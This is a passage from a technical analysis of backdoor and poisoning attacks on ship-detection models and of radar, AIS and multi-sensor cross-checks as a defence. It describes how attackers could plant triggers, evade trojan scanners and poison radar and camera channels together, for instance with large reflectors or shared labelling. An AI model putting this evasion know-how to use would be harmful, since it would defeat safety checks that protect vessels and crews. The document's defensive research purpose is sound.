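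The check is also much less useful if the labels came from AIS. Comparing them with the same messages would reveal later edits to the files, but it wouldn't show that the messages were true. An attacker could send a tanker's AIS message from a small boat while the developer's ship was filming, and the false label would enter the training set without anyone breaking into a computer. Radar could expose this, since its distance measurement does not depend on the message.

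A more basic limit is that most pictures have no matching record from a second sensor. Photographs from the web have no radar record, and neither do the everyday photographs developers usually start training a detector on. The organisations that can make the comparison are mainly those that collect their own data at sea, and they are the least exposed to poison from strangers. The comparison would still protect them against an attack like the Plymouth one, in which someone changes the stored files, as long as the attacker can't also change the radar recordings to match.

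The next table lists the kinds of poison each search should find. The first two entries in the first row have some experimental support from other kinds of pictures, and the rest are expectations.

| Poison in the training set | Patch search (AutoDetect) | Picture against label (VDC) | Radar and AIS against label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buoy with a patch, labelled "tanker" | Yes, if the patch is large and conspicuous | Yes | Yes |
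| Buoy without a patch, labelled "tanker" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ship with a patch, annotation deleted | Yes, if the patch is large and conspicuous | No, there is no label to question | Yes, there is an echo with no annotation |
| Speedboat labelled "fishing boat" | Only if it has a patch | Perhaps | Only if it sends AIS |
| Visible trigger in the background, labels true | Perhaps | No | No |
| Faint changes to pixels, labels true | Unlikely | No | No |

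The last two rows are clean-label poisoning. If an attacker slightly alters a picture of a buoy and leaves the label "buoy", the radar shows a small object, which is consistent with the label. Because the label is correct, comparing it with the truth can't expose the attack. Zhu and colleagues say their method doesn't suit such attacks for this reason.

### Inspecting the finished model

A buyer may receive only the trained model. In 2020 IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started the TrojAI programme, which concentrated on this case. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes a series of contests in which teams wrote programs, called scanners, to judge whether a model contains a backdoor. The teams tested their scanners on clean and backdoored models that the organisers had prepared.

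Two approaches did best. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's internal numbers without showing it any pictures. It is fast, but it works less well on large models and when the scanner has few known examples to learn from. Trigger inversion takes much more computing and tries to reconstruct the trigger. In its usual form, it searches for a pattern p and a mask m, which says where the pattern goes, that minimise

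Σ L(f((1 − m)·x + m·p), target class) + λ × size of m

The sum is low when the pattern makes the model assign clean pictures x to the target class, and the last term favours small patterns. If a very small pattern is enough to make the model classify buoys as tankers, someone has probably trained the model to respond to it.

Trigger inversion has to search much more in object detectors than in image classifiers, because each picture has many boxes and any class could be the victim or the target. Scanners built for image classifiers took 50 hours per model on average, but the contest allowed ten minutes. A scanner called ODSCAN cut the time to a few hundred seconds by first selecting the most likely pairs of victim and target classes, then concentrating on the boxes where the target class was gaining confidence. Trigger inversion reached an AUROC of 0.96 in the contest's 2022 round for object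 detectors and 0.93 in the harder 2023 round.

Scanners in these contests flagged some clean models by mistake. Clean models learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and these can create weaknesses that look like backdoors. Scanners also tended to fit the conditions of a particular round too closely. Many were sensitive to details such as how long the organisers had trained the models, so a scanner that scored well in a contest may do worse on a detector from an unknown supplier.

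Later work showed how narrow the success was. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* tested ODSCAN on backdoors that affect the whole scene instead of one chosen class, and it passed every backdoored model as clean. The same study proposes another scanner, DistScan, which doesn't look for a trigger. A detector produces a great many candidate boxes before its software discards the weak and duplicate ones. On clean pictures, DistScan counts how often each class appears among the candidates and compares those shares, B, with the shares in the training annotations, R:

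difference = ½ Σ B log(B ÷ M) + ½ Σ R log(R ÷ M), where M = (B + R) ÷ 2

The result is zero when a class's share of the candidates matches its share of the training annotations. If tankers made up 5% of the annotations but 9% of the candidates, that would be some evidence of a backdoor with "tanker" as its target. So a backdoored model can differ from a clean one on ordinary pictures, though not in the final labels that a cross-check uses.

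DistScan classified 97% of 288 models correctly. That figure somewhat overstates its accuracy, because the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best result on those same models and kept only backdoors that almost completely disabled the detector. On other attacks and model designs, including YOLOv8, its average AUROC was 0.87, compared with 0.58 for ODSCAN. DistScan also needs the class counts of the training data, which a dishonest supplier could falsify.

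### What inspection leaves for the run-time check

Scanners miss some backdoors. In one test on YOLOv5 models, with an attack that changes objects' classes, DistScan raised no false alarms but missed 3 of 18 backdoored models. An attacker who knows the scanners can also train backdoors to evade them. One TrojAI team trained backdoors to smooth out the signal that trigger inversion follows, and trigger inversion no longer found them.

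Backdoors that work only some of the time may also be harder to find. Reese and colleagues report tests of scanners on language models with these weak triggers. In one round, the scanners did almost as well as before. Another round had only 12 such models. In that round, four scanners with perfect scores on strong triggers did much worse on weak ones in some cases, and the worst result was close to guessing. It is unknown whether scanners for ship detectors would have the same trouble.

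Defenders of run-time checks also point out that the earlier defences require data and access that a shipowner rarely has. A company that buys a navigation system might get neither the training pictures nor the class counts, and may see only the labels on the screen. Radar and AIS, however, are already on the bridge. A run-time check can catch a wrong label whether it came from false annotations, clean-label poison or an innocent shortcut, provided that the second sensor can distinguish the true class from the wrong one. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations filter inputs and monitor models in use as well as inspecting them, because no single safeguard is enough. They also consider completely removing a known backdoor an unsolved problem, so a buyer whose inspection finds one may still have to discard the model.

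The run-time check could also make a later inspection much easier. Trigger inversion is slow because it has to search for both the trigger's appearance and its position. If the radar contradicts a "tanker" label and the ship saves the image, that image may contain the trigger. The developer can then cover one part of the image at a time until the label changes back to "buoy".

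## Can radar tell a buoy from a tanker?

Searching a saved image for a trigger makes sense only if the radar contradicted the label, which is possible only if buoys and tankers produce different echoes. A marine radar gives four clues about an object: the strength of its echo, the echo's length along the line of sight (range), its width across the line of sight (bearing), and the object's motion.

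### Echo strength

An object's radar cross-section, given in square metres, measures how strongly it reflects radar. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, defines it by comparison with a metal sphere in its *Revised Performance Standards for Radar Reflectors* (2004). An object with a cross-section of 5 square metres returns as much energy as a metal sphere about 2.5 metres across.

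The first four rows of the table come from IMO's *Adoption of the Revised Performance Standards for Radar Equipment* (Resolution MSC.192(79), 2004). For ships, the standard specifies heights instead of cross-sections, so the last row uses a formula from the US Naval Research Laboratory.

| Object | Cross-section, X-band | Cross-section, S-band | Distance at which an X-band radar must detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
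| Channel marker, 1 metre high | 1 m² | 0.1 m² | 2.0 nautical miles |
| 10-metre boat without a reflector | 2.5 m² | 1.4 m² | 3.4 nautical miles |
| Typical buoy | 5 m² | 0.5 m² | 4.6 nautical miles |
| Buoy with a corner reflector | 10 m² | 1 m² | 4.9 nautical miles |
| Ship displacing 10,000 tons | about 140,000 m² | about 88,000 m² | 11 nautical miles (ships over 5,000 gross tons) |

At X-band the typical buoy has twice the cross-section of the 10-metre boat, so a stronger echo doesn't always mean a larger object. But the gap between the buoy and the ship is enormous. Skolnik and Shaddix (1973), in *Potential Applications of Other-Radar Technology to Civil Marine Radar*, fitted this formula to X-band measurements of ships:

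cross-section in m² = 3,500 × (displacement in thousands of tons)^1.6

It gives the median for a ship seen diagonally from ahead or behind. Echoes vary from moment to moment, but in their data the middle 60% of readings fell between about half and twice the median.

Another rule of thumb gives much lower figures. GlobalSpec's *Target Detection by Marine Radar*, which reproduces parts of a handbook by John Briggs, puts a ship's cross-section in square meters within a factor of about three of its gross tonnage. A tanker displacing 10,000 tons might have a gross tonnage of 5,000, which would mean a cross-section between 1,600 and 16,000 m². The two rules' estimates therefore differ by a factor of at least nine. Even the lowest estimate is more than 300 times the cross-section of a typical buoy.

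Distance affects echo strength too. The power that returns to the antenna is proportional to

cross-section ÷ distance⁴

so a buoy half a nautical mile away returns as much power as the 10,000-ton ship at about 6.5 nautical miles. Software can correct for this because the radar measures distance. Reflections from the water are harder to correct for, since the direct and reflected waves can either reinforce or cancel each other. GlobalSpec describes this as most severe in calm water, and as a problem for small objects much more than for large ones. At most, it makes a buoy's echo 16 times stronger, which still leaves it about 20 times weaker than the lowest estimate for the tanker.

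Echo strength should therefore separate the two easily if the system records it. In *A Study on Identification of Ship Type by B-Scope Radar Image*, Hidaka, Nakamura and colleagues connected a converter to their radar to store each echo's strength on a scale of 4,096 steps, and switched off the controls that suppress clutter. An ordinary radar screen keeps much less of this information. Operators adjust the gain, and a buoy and a tanker may both appear at full brightness. The Plymouth system's radar detector works from pictures of the screen, so it probably loses much of the information about echo strength, which is the best clue, and has to rely on the echo's apparent size.

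### Extent in range and bearing

A radar spreads every echo out, even that of a tiny object. In range, the spread depends on how long each pulse lasts:

spread in range = speed of light × pulse length ÷ 2

Hidaka and colleagues used a pulse of 0.3 microseconds, which gives a spread of 45 metres. A pulse of 0.05 microseconds gives a spread of 7.5 metres. For a given pulse length, the spread is the same at every distance.

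In bearing, the spread depends on the beam's width, which is the angle between the two directions in which the power falls to half its peak. As *Radar Navigation* explains, a longer antenna produces a narrower beam. The spread grows with distance:

spread in bearing = distance × beam width in radians

At 3 nautical miles, a 1-degree beam is about 97 metres wide. A 5-degree beam, typical of antennas that fit on small boats, is about 485 metres wide. A buoy's echo can therefore look as wide as a ship.

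The next table shows the approximate echo sizes of a 3-metre buoy and a tanker 200 metres long and 32 metres wide, both 3 nautical miles away. These are geometric calculations, not measurements. They add the radar's spread to the object's size and assume a 0.3-microsecond pulse.

| Object | Extent in range | Extent in bearing, 1-degree beam | Extent in bearing, 5-degree beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buoy | 48 m | 100 m | 488 m |
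| Tanker, end-on | 245 m | 129 m | 517 m |
| Tanker at 45 degrees | 209 m | 261 m | 649 m |
| Tanker, broadside | 77 m | 297 m | 685 m |

An end-on tanker is hard to tell from a buoy by the width of its echo in bearing, but its echo is five times as long in range as the buoy's. If the bow hides part of the deck, the tanker can appear as two echoes, one from the bow and one from the bridge. For a broadside tanker, bearing is a better clue than range if the beam is narrow. With the 5-degree beam, neither clue is strong, because the broadside tanker's echo is only about 1.6 times as long and 1.4 times as wide as the buoy's. Wave clutter or a change of gain could easily hide such a difference.

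A shorter pulse makes it easier to tell the two apart when the tanker is broadside to the radar. With a 0.05-microsecond pulse, the tanker's echo would extend about 40 metres in range and the buoy's about 10. But Skolnik and Shaddix note that conventional marine radars generally run at lower average power in short-pulse mode, which makes weak echoes harder to detect.

In practice, 3 nautical miles may be too far to matter, because a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels would show a 3-metre buoy at that distance as about one pixel wide, too small for any detector to label. If the detector needs 15 pixels, it can label the buoy only within about 400 metres. At that range, even a 5-degree radar beam is only 35 metres wide, and the buoy's echo looks nothing like a 200-metre ship's. The wide beam matters mainly for cameras with powerful zoom lenses.

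Calculating the object's width from the radar's distance and the camera's box avoids the problem altogether, because it doesn't use the echo's size.

### Repeated scans and motion

An antenna turning at 24 revolutions per minute scans an object every 2.5 seconds. Averaging the scans smooths out random changes in signal strength and removes most wave echoes, which don't persist. It doesn't remove the beam's spread, because that error is the same on every scan.

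Changes in the echo from scan to scan are a clue to the type of target. According to GlobalSpec, a large ship's echo fluctuates as the ship and the radar move, while a fixed reflector's echo stays steady. But a floating buoy tilts and bobs, so its echo may be less steady than a fixed reflector's.

Motion is more useful for telling the two apart. A ship at 10 knots travels about 309 metres in a minute. The IMO requires a radar's bearings to be accurate to within 1 degree, or 97 metres at 3 nautical miles, so a minute or two of tracking is usually enough to show that an object is moving and so isn't a moored buoy. ECO Magazine's *Marine Radar Can Accurately Monitor Vessel Speeds to Protect Whales* describes research in which radar detected speeding vessels with 95% confidence.

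Zero speed over the ground fits a buoy, but it also fits a tanker at anchor. An anchored tanker causes a second problem, because software usually works out which way a ship is pointing from its course. The radar measures only the part of the ship's length that lies along the line of sight, so

length ≈ extent in range ÷ cos(angle between the hull and the line of sight)

The angle is unknown without a course. Even for a moving ship, the formula fails near broadside. At 85 degrees, a 5-metre measurement error becomes a 57-metre error in the calculated length. Bennett (2026) describes a method for a more sophisticated imaging radar. The method estimates the angle from the radar signal and aims to measure ships' lengths to within 10%.

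The observing ship's own movement can help tell a tanker from a buoy. Suppose the ship passes the anchored tanker at 12 knots, starting 3 nautical miles off the tanker's side. After 10 minutes, its viewing angle has changed by about 34 degrees, and the echo's extent in range has grown from 77 metres to about 183. A buoy's echo stays at 48 metres from every direction. This method also works with a wide beam, but it takes time that a crew in a busy channel may not have.

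An electronic chart can also help with stationary objects. *Multimodal and Multiview Deep Fusion for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2025) uses charts that list each buoy's type, colour and shape. If the vision model labels an object a tanker exactly where the chart shows a buoy, and the radar echo there is small and stationary, the label is probably wrong. But temporary buoys and fishing markers may not be on the chart.

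### Reflectors, beacons, waves and merged echoes

Many buoys carry a corner reflector, three metal plates at right angles that send radar waves back the way they came. The standard's typical reflector only doubles the buoy's cross-section, from 5 to 10 m². But a larger reflector is surprisingly powerful. For one with triangular plates, the standard formula for the peak cross-section is

cross-section = 4πa⁴ ÷ 3λ²

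where a is the length of the edges that meet at the corner and λ is the radar's wavelength, about 3.2 centimetres at X-band. An edge of 22 centimetres gives about 10 m², and one of 2.4 metres gives about 140,000 m², the same as the 10,000-ton ship. To match the lowest estimate for that ship, 80 centimetres would be enough.

A radar decoy would have to be about as big as a tanker to imitate the tanker's extent, but not to imitate its echo strength. This weakens Walter and colleagues' assumption that any convincing decoy would have to be that big. An attacker could put a large reflector on the same buoy as the trigger, and a check that used strength alone would then accept the "tanker" label. The reflector would work best from certain directions, so its echo might fade as the ship moved past.

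Comparing two radar bands might expose such a decoy. A corner reflector's cross-section is about ten times smaller at S-band than at X-band, because it depends on the square of the wavelength. A ship's cross-section falls by less than half in Skolnik and Shaddix's formulas. The first table shows the same contrast between the buoys and the 10-metre boat. This is an untested inference from reference values, and it requires a ship that has both kinds of radar and records echo strength.

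Active devices make it harder to tell a buoy from a ship. A radar target enhancer amplifies the pulse it receives and sends it back, so a small object can have a strong echo. A radar beacon transmits its own coded signal when a radar pulse reaches it, and this signal appears on the screen as a line extending outward from just behind the buoy. Software that measures only an echo's length in range could mistake the line for a long ship, but a navigator who knows the code would recognise the buoy. IMO requires X-band radars to be able to show these beacons. Some signal processing can remove them from the screen, so operators must be able to switch that processing off.

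Waves produce false echoes. Skolnik and Shaddix put the largest at about 1 m², which is as strong as the echo from a small channel marker. These false echoes grow quickly as the wind rises from about 5 knots to 15 or 20 knots, and more slowly after that. With very fine resolution, an automatic detector may need a threshold 10 to 100 times higher to avoid reporting them, and it would then miss many buoys. Heavy rain also hides weak echoes.

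These conditions degrade a buoy's echo much more than a tanker's, so they don't necessarily defeat the check. If the camera model reports a tanker 400 metres away and the radar shows only clutter there, the label is still suspicious, because a tanker should stand out. Clutter is more of a problem when it merges with a buoy's echo and makes the buoy look larger.

Radar can also merge two real objects into one echo. The IMO standard requires a radar to separate small objects 40 metres apart in range or 2.5 degrees apart in bearing, and specifies short-range settings for the test. At 3 nautical miles, 2.5 degrees is 242 metres. A buoy 200 metres to one side of a passing ship could share one large echo with it, and that echo would appear to confirm the "tanker" label on the buoy. The echoes separate once the ship moves on, so a system should repeat the check instead of accepting the label permanently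 after one match.

### How well trained models classify echoes

Hidaka and colleagues tried to identify ship types automatically from the echoes of an ordinary X-band radar with a 1.2-degree beam. In one day, they took 232 measurements from a small training ship between the Japanese ports of Kure and Hiroshima, at an average distance of 1.1 kilometres. Most of the vessels they measured were under 500 gross tons. They corrected each echo's strength and width to a standard distance of 1,000 metres, then trained a neural network on the 202 echoes from the four most common types.

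The table shows how the network classified echoes that it had not trained on.

| True type | Called fishing or pleasure boat | Called cargo ship | Called ferry | Called high-speed ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing or pleasure boat | 78% | 11% | 2% | 9% |
| Cargo ship (including tankers) | 0% | 58% | 20% | 22% |
| Ferry | 0% | 24% | 56% | 20% |
| High-speed or passenger ship | 16% | 4% | 27% | 53% |

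The network's average accuracy was 61%, compared with 25% for guessing. That is too low for it to overrule a camera's label on its own, but it never mistook a cargo ship or a ferry for a fishing boat. Most of its errors confused the three types of ship with one another, which suggests that it learned more about size than about type.

The test did not include buoys and used only about 50 echoes of each type, which is very few. Hidaka and colleagues don't say whether echoes from one vessel could appear in both the training and the test data, which would make the results look better than they are. But a large tanker should be easier to tell from a buoy than a small cargo ship is from a fishing boat.

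*Identifying Ships From Radar Blips Like Humans Using a Customized Neural Network* reports much higher scores for a simpler task, recognising which blips on a marine radar picture are ships. The network found 97% of the ships, and 93% of the blips it marked as ships were ships. It could help catch a buoy labelled "tanker" if it reliably rejects buoys, but it could score well overall mostly by rejecting land and clutter.

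Ship types are hard to tell apart even in detailed radar images. *NASTaR* (2025) presents 3,415 satellite radar images of ships with labels from AIS. Standard models scored just over 60% on four major types and over 75% on telling cargo ships from tankers, but over 87% on identifying fishing vessels. These percentages don't carry over directly to marine radar, which scans ships from across the water rather than from above. They still suggest that finer images won't fully solve the problem of telling large ships apart.

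### AIS as evidence of class

AIS includes a type code that distinguishes tankers from cargo ships. Ships send this code only every 6 minutes, so a system that requires it immediately will wrongly flag real tankers as suspicious.

As with training labels, a missing message is weaker evidence where many real tankers don't transmit. Suppose the ship receives messages from 97% of nearby tankers and 10% of buoys, since some buoys have transmitters that identify them as navigation aids. A buoy is then 30 times as likely as a tanker to be silent (0.90 ÷ 0.03). Where 40% of tankers switch off their transmitters, it is only about twice as likely. For small craft, silence is weak evidence anywhere. ECO Magazine cites a study in which small boats, which often don't appear on AIS, made up as much as 34% of traffic in busy ports such as San Francisco Bay.

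An AIS message, when present, can also be wrong. Reifschneider notes that crews enter names and vessel types by hand and that the entries are unreliable in practice. If a system compares the vessel type with the motion reported by AIS, an attacker who controls the transmitter controls both. The motion should therefore come from radar.

An accurate AIS message can also appear to conflict with radar. *Improved Fusion of AIS Data for Multiple Extended Object Tracking*, by Baerveldt, Shuai and Brekke, points out that a ship's AIS position can be some distance from its centre. On a 200-metre tanker with its antenna near the stern, that distance could be 80 metres or more. Unless the system corrects for this, a position check could reject real tankers.

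### Objects of similar size

Radar is poor at catching a wrong label when the label names something about as large as the real object. Ocean Navigator gives radar cross-sections of about 1 m² for a person or a small inflatable, 5 m² for a typical pleasure boat and 10 m² for a large recreational vessel. The standard gives the same three values for a channel marker, a buoy and a buoy with a reflector. If a poisoned model labels a stationary boat as a buoy, the echo will usually fit both labels until the boat moves.

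A fishing boat and a patrol boat of equal size are even harder to tell apart, because both move. In the AIS data that Reifschneider used, only one fishing trip in twenty reached about 15.6 knots, ignoring brief peaks. A converted patrol boat used in attacks in the Red Sea reached 45 knots. A speed of 30 knots would clearly contradict the label "fishing boat", but the attacker can choose to travel at 10 knots, which would fit the label.

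### LiDAR and thermal cameras

Within its range of about 200 metres, LiDAR could almost certainly distinguish a buoy from a tanker, and it might distinguish a fishing boat's gear from a patrol boat's deck. But a large ship may need more than 200 metres to stop or turn, so the LiDAR data could come too late to avoid a collision.

A thermal camera records infrared radiation from warm surfaces, so it works at night and can show a running engine or a hot funnel. Unlike radar, it also shows an object's outline. Like an ordinary camera, it produces a flat image without distances, and it needs its own trained model to identify objects. In Wright's tests, smoke, fog and rain all degraded an infrared camera's image, and rain did so roughly in proportion to how heavily it fell.

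For *Multimodal and Multiview Deep Fusion for Autonomous Marine Navigation*, researchers fitted a single Danish tugboat with colour and thermal cameras, two LiDAR units and an X-band radar.

The last table lists which label errors each sensor could expose. The entries are expectations based on the evidence above, not results from tests on poisoned models. They assume the system has matched the contacts correctly.

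| Real object | Camera model's label | Radar | AIS | LiDAR, within 200 m | Thermal camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buoy | Tanker | Yes at short range; doubtful several miles away with a wide beam, unless the system records echo strength | Silence counts against the label | Yes | Probably |
| Tanker | Buoy | Yes, with the same limits | Yes, if the tanker transmits | Yes | Probably |
| Buoy | Small boat | Rarely, though a chart may help | Only if the buoy transmits | Yes | Perhaps, if the buoy's outline is clear |
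| Small boat | Buoy | Yes, once the boat moves | Only if the boat transmits | Yes | Perhaps, if the engine is warm |
| Patrol boat | Fishing boat of equal size | Only if it moves too fast for a fishing boat | Only if it transmits its true type | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Cargo ship | Tanker of equal size | Rarely | Yes, if the type code is correct | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Any ship | None, because the model misses it | Yes | Yes, if the ship transmits | Yes | Yes, if its own model detects the ship |

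## Do the two sensor channels fail separately?

The value of a cross-check depends on how often each channel errs and on whether both err on the same objects. If the camera model and the radar channel both classify a buoy as a large ship, the check finds no conflict. A radar channel that usually distinguishes buoys from tankers is therefore no help if it is wrong whenever the camera model is wrong.

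### The chance that both channels err

Suppose the camera channel is wrong about a share e₁ of contacts and the radar channel about a share e₂. If the errors are unrelated, both channels are wrong about a share e₁ × e₂. More generally,

chance that both err = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

ρ is the correlation between the two channels' errors. It is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when both channels are wrong about exactly the same contacts. The formula is a rearrangement of the definition of correlation. The table assumes that each channel is wrong about 1% of contacts.

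| Correlation ρ | Both channels wrong | Share of camera errors where the radar is wrong too |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 2% |
| 0.25 | 0.26% | 26% |
| 0.6 | 0.60% | 60% |

The last column shows the share of camera errors that a cross-check could miss. It is an upper limit because the camera and radar can both be wrong but still disagree, which the cross-check would catch. But if the radar channel outputs only "large" or "small", two answers that are both wrong about size always match.

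Errors can be correlated without any shared fault. Suppose both channels are wrong about 0.5% of contacts on nine days out of ten, and about 5.5% on the tenth day, when it rains hard. Each channel's error rate still averages 1%. Even if the errors are unrelated on any given day, both channels are wrong about 0.03% of contacts overall, which is three times the figure in the first row of the table, although the correlation between their errors is only 0.02.

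A correlation also means little without the error rates. If the camera is wrong about 1% of contacts and the radar about 10%, ρ can't rise above about 0.3, which it reaches when the radar is wrong every time the camera is.

### When agreement is good evidence

Agreement between two channels is appealing evidence because operators can measure it without knowing the truth about any contact. The theory of when it is good evidence comes from research on co-training, which trains two models with few labelled examples. Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, considered web pages that a program can classify from either the words on the page or the words in links pointing to it. They assumed that these two views are conditionally independent given the label, meaning that once you know the kind of page, the words on it tell you nothing more about the words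 in the links.

In 2001, Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, proved that under this assumption disagreement limits error. For a very large sample, and channels that agree more often than not on every class, their bound on the camera's errors comes to

camera's error rate on buoys ≤ d ÷ (1 − 2d)

where d is the share of the radar channel's "buoys" that the camera calls something else. If d is 2%, the camera is wrong about at most 2.1% of buoys. The reasoning is that a camera model that got many buoys wrong, independently of the radar, would also get many of the buoys wrong that the radar got right. Those would show up as disagreements.

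The bound holds only up to a relabelling of the classes, so it can't rule out poisoning that makes both channels swap "buoy" and "tanker". The two channels would agree perfectly and always be wrong. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest using a small amount of labelled data to find out which relabelling has occurred. A few labelled buoys would expose a permanent swap, but not one that happens only when a trigger is present.

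They also say the independence assumption is at best approximately true in practice. At sea, distance alone breaks it, because a faraway buoy is hard for both sensors to detect. An attacker can also break it on purpose by attaching a visual trigger and a large radar reflector to the same buoy.

Engineers of self-driving cars have used a weaker condition. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, a proposal from the company Mobileye, call two errors one-sided c-approximately independent if

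chance that both err ≤ c × e₁ × e₂

The condition is one-sided because it does no harm if the errors coincide less often than chance predicts. In their design, three subsystems vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If each misses a danger with probability at most p, and raises a false alarm with probability at most p, the vote is wrong with probability at most 6cp². The factor of 6 comes from three pairs of subsystems and two kinds of mistake. They want at most one such mistake in a billion hours. Testing a whole system to that standard takes about a billion hours of driving, but they argue that about 100,000 hours are enough if the subsystems can be tested separately.

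All of this depends on c staying small. For two channels with the same error rate e,

c = 1 + ρ(1 − e) ÷ e

so the last row of the table, with a correlation of 0.6, corresponds to a c of about 60. The formula also shows that a fixed correlation does more damage as the channels improve. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, an industry paper from Intel, assumes complete independence between a camera channel and a radar-LiDAR channel. If each fails with a probability of 2 in 100,000, both fail together with a probability of 4 in 10 billion. A correlation of just 0.01 would make joint failures 500 times as common, and the second channel would then make the car about 100 times safer instead of 50,000 times.

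Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that c is small but do not measure it. Radar works well in bad weather but can react to irrelevant metal objects, while a camera has the opposite strengths. Fog affects both cameras and LiDAR, but a camera tends to miss objects, whereas LiDAR may report objects that aren't there because its light reflects off droplets. This argument is reasonable for missed objects and false contacts, but it applies much less to wrong labels, where both sensors detect a real object in the right place.

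### Measured correlation between networks

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) measured how much the errors of separately trained networks overlap in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test*. They trained pairs of small image classifiers on handwritten letters and on small photographs of animals and vehicles. In some pairs, the two networks learned from separate sets of pictures, had different architectures, or had their starting values set by different methods.

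| What differed between the two networks | Correlation, letters | Correlation, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Architecture and starting values | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Training pictures | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| All three | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Changing the architecture made almost no difference. Only training the models on separate pictures helped, and even then the correlation stayed near 0.6. A shipowner who buys two different models trained on the same pictures should therefore expect little independence between them.

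The networks' errors coincided most when the networks were most confident. When Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the pictures by how uncertain the networks were, the correlation between their errors was about 0.25 among the most uncertain eighth and close to 1 among the most confident. Some of those pictures may have had wrong labels in the test data, in which case two good networks would both give the true answer and be marked wrong. Either way, high confidence from both networks did not indicate that their errors were independent.

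With a strong enough penalty, training two networks to avoid each other's mistakes brought the correlation between their errors below 0.3, but it also lowered their average accuracy from 91% to about 72%.

The researchers imitated different sensors by rotating three-dimensional models of handwritten digits to five angles and flattening each view into a picture. Five networks, each trained separately on a different angle, had an average correlation of 0.24, compared with 0.67 for five networks that were all given the same pictures of letters. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ and the networks with separate views were individually much less accurate, but it suggests that different views reduce shared errors far more than different architectures do.

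Gottschalk and colleagues caution that the result doesn't apply directly to cameras, LiDAR and radar. Real sensors differ in their physics as well as their viewing angle, so their errors might coincide less often. But the simulated views had no rain, glare or distance to degrade them all at once, so errors on a ship could also be more correlated.

Cao and colleagues' comparison of camera and LiDAR detectors provides some evidence from real sensors. In it, 9% of objects were found only by the camera detector and 22% only by the LiDAR detector. Whether the misses were correlated also depends on the share of objects that both detectors missed. That share would be about 3% if the misses were unrelated, and higher if they tended to coincide. Even that share would measure missed objects, not wrong labels.

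A ship operator could measure the correlation directly but would need a large test. The formula Gottschalk and colleagues use requires about 38,000 contacts whose true class is known to show with 95% confidence that ρ is below 0.01, even if the real correlation is zero. A thousand frames of the same ferry would count as little more than one contact.

### Why poisoning changes the calculation

All these figures describe unintended errors. With a poisoned model, an attacker chooses when the errors happen and what the wrong answer is. The correlation on ordinary contacts is therefore almost no evidence about the contacts the attacker targets.

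Suppose a trigger makes the camera model call a buoy a tanker 80% of the time. If the attacker has no influence over the radar channel, the radar is wrong as often as usual, say 1% of the time, and the false label goes undetected in 0.8% of attempts. If the attacker has also planted a backdoor that makes the radar channel report a tanker 80% of the time, both channels agree on the false label in 64% of attempts.

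Ordinary monitoring would miss the difference because, if one contact in 100,000 carries the trigger, the second attack raises the overall rate of joint errors only from 0.01% to about 0.0106%. Two channels can have a measured correlation of zero and still fail together when the attacker uses the trigger.

Whether one attacker can poison both channels depends less on the physics of the sensors than on who labels the data, who trains the models and which files the two channels share.

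### Routes into both channels

The most obvious way for both channels to fail together is through the labelling team. People usually label radar recordings with the help of the matching video, because an echo alone rarely shows what an object is. An annotator who labels a buoy "tanker" in the video can give its echo the same wrong label at the same time, either deliberately or by accident.

Relying on a single supplier creates a broader version of the same problem. A company that sells a complete bridge system may train every model in it, so a saboteur there could alter them all. The signatures and hashes would still match, because the altered files would be the official ones.

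The two channels may also fail together because of how the radar model was trained. Labelling radar by hand is slow, so a developer can run a camera model on the video and use its output to label the radar recordings. Co-training works similarly, with each view supplying labels for the other. This can teach the radar model to repeat the camera model's mistakes. If the camera model labels every large barge a tanker, the radar model will learn to do the same, and the two will agree.

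A backdoor is harder to pass on in this way. Suppose the recordings contain 1,100 buoys, 100 of them with a coloured patch that makes the poisoned camera model classify them as tankers. The radar model then trains on 1,000 buoy echoes labelled "buoy" and 100 labelled "tanker". The patch doesn't show on radar, so the two groups look the same. The radar model does best by giving "tanker" a probability of about 9% for every buoy echo, so it still classifies them all as buoys. It therefore disagrees with the camera model about the patched buoys, and the cross-check still works.

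The result changes if the patched buoys also carry large reflectors. The 100 echoes are then unusually strong for their size, and the radar model can learn that such an echo means "tanker". The attacker would then have planted a backdoor in the radar model without touching any radar file. This prediction is based on how training works and would need testing on real radar data. A simple precaution would be to label the radar data using a source other than the camera model that the radar is meant to check.

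### Shared parts of the Plymouth system

The Plymouth system's three detectors are less independent than they look, because Walter and colleagues started all of them from the same downloaded model and labelled all the data themselves. An attacker who tampered with that model, or with the store of labelled recordings, could affect all three. The detectors also share an architecture, but this is probably a smaller concern, judging by the 2021 experiments.

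How the images reach the detectors may matter more. Walter and colleagues describe combining the camera, radar and AIS displays into one image and passing it through all three models. If the radar detector receives the whole image, it also receives the camera's view of the buoy. A trigger patch on the buoy could then activate a backdoor in the radar detector, although no real radar would register the patch. The most useful backdoor for an attacker would probably enlarge the radar detector's box, because the system compares the radar contact's size with the length in the AIS message.

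Radar and AIS also seem to share one navigation display. In training, most AIS symbols for ships would lie on or beside an echo. The radar detector could therefore learn to treat the symbol as a sign of an echo, and a false AIS message would then make both channels report a ship. Walter and colleagues did not test for this, but a developer could do so by deleting the AIS symbols from some pictures and checking whether the radar detector still finds the same contacts.

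Cropping the image so that each detector receives only its own display would close the first of these routes. Capturing the radar picture before the software draws AIS symbols on it would close the second. Neither change would help if someone had altered the stored labels for all three channels.

### Poisoning the LiDAR channel

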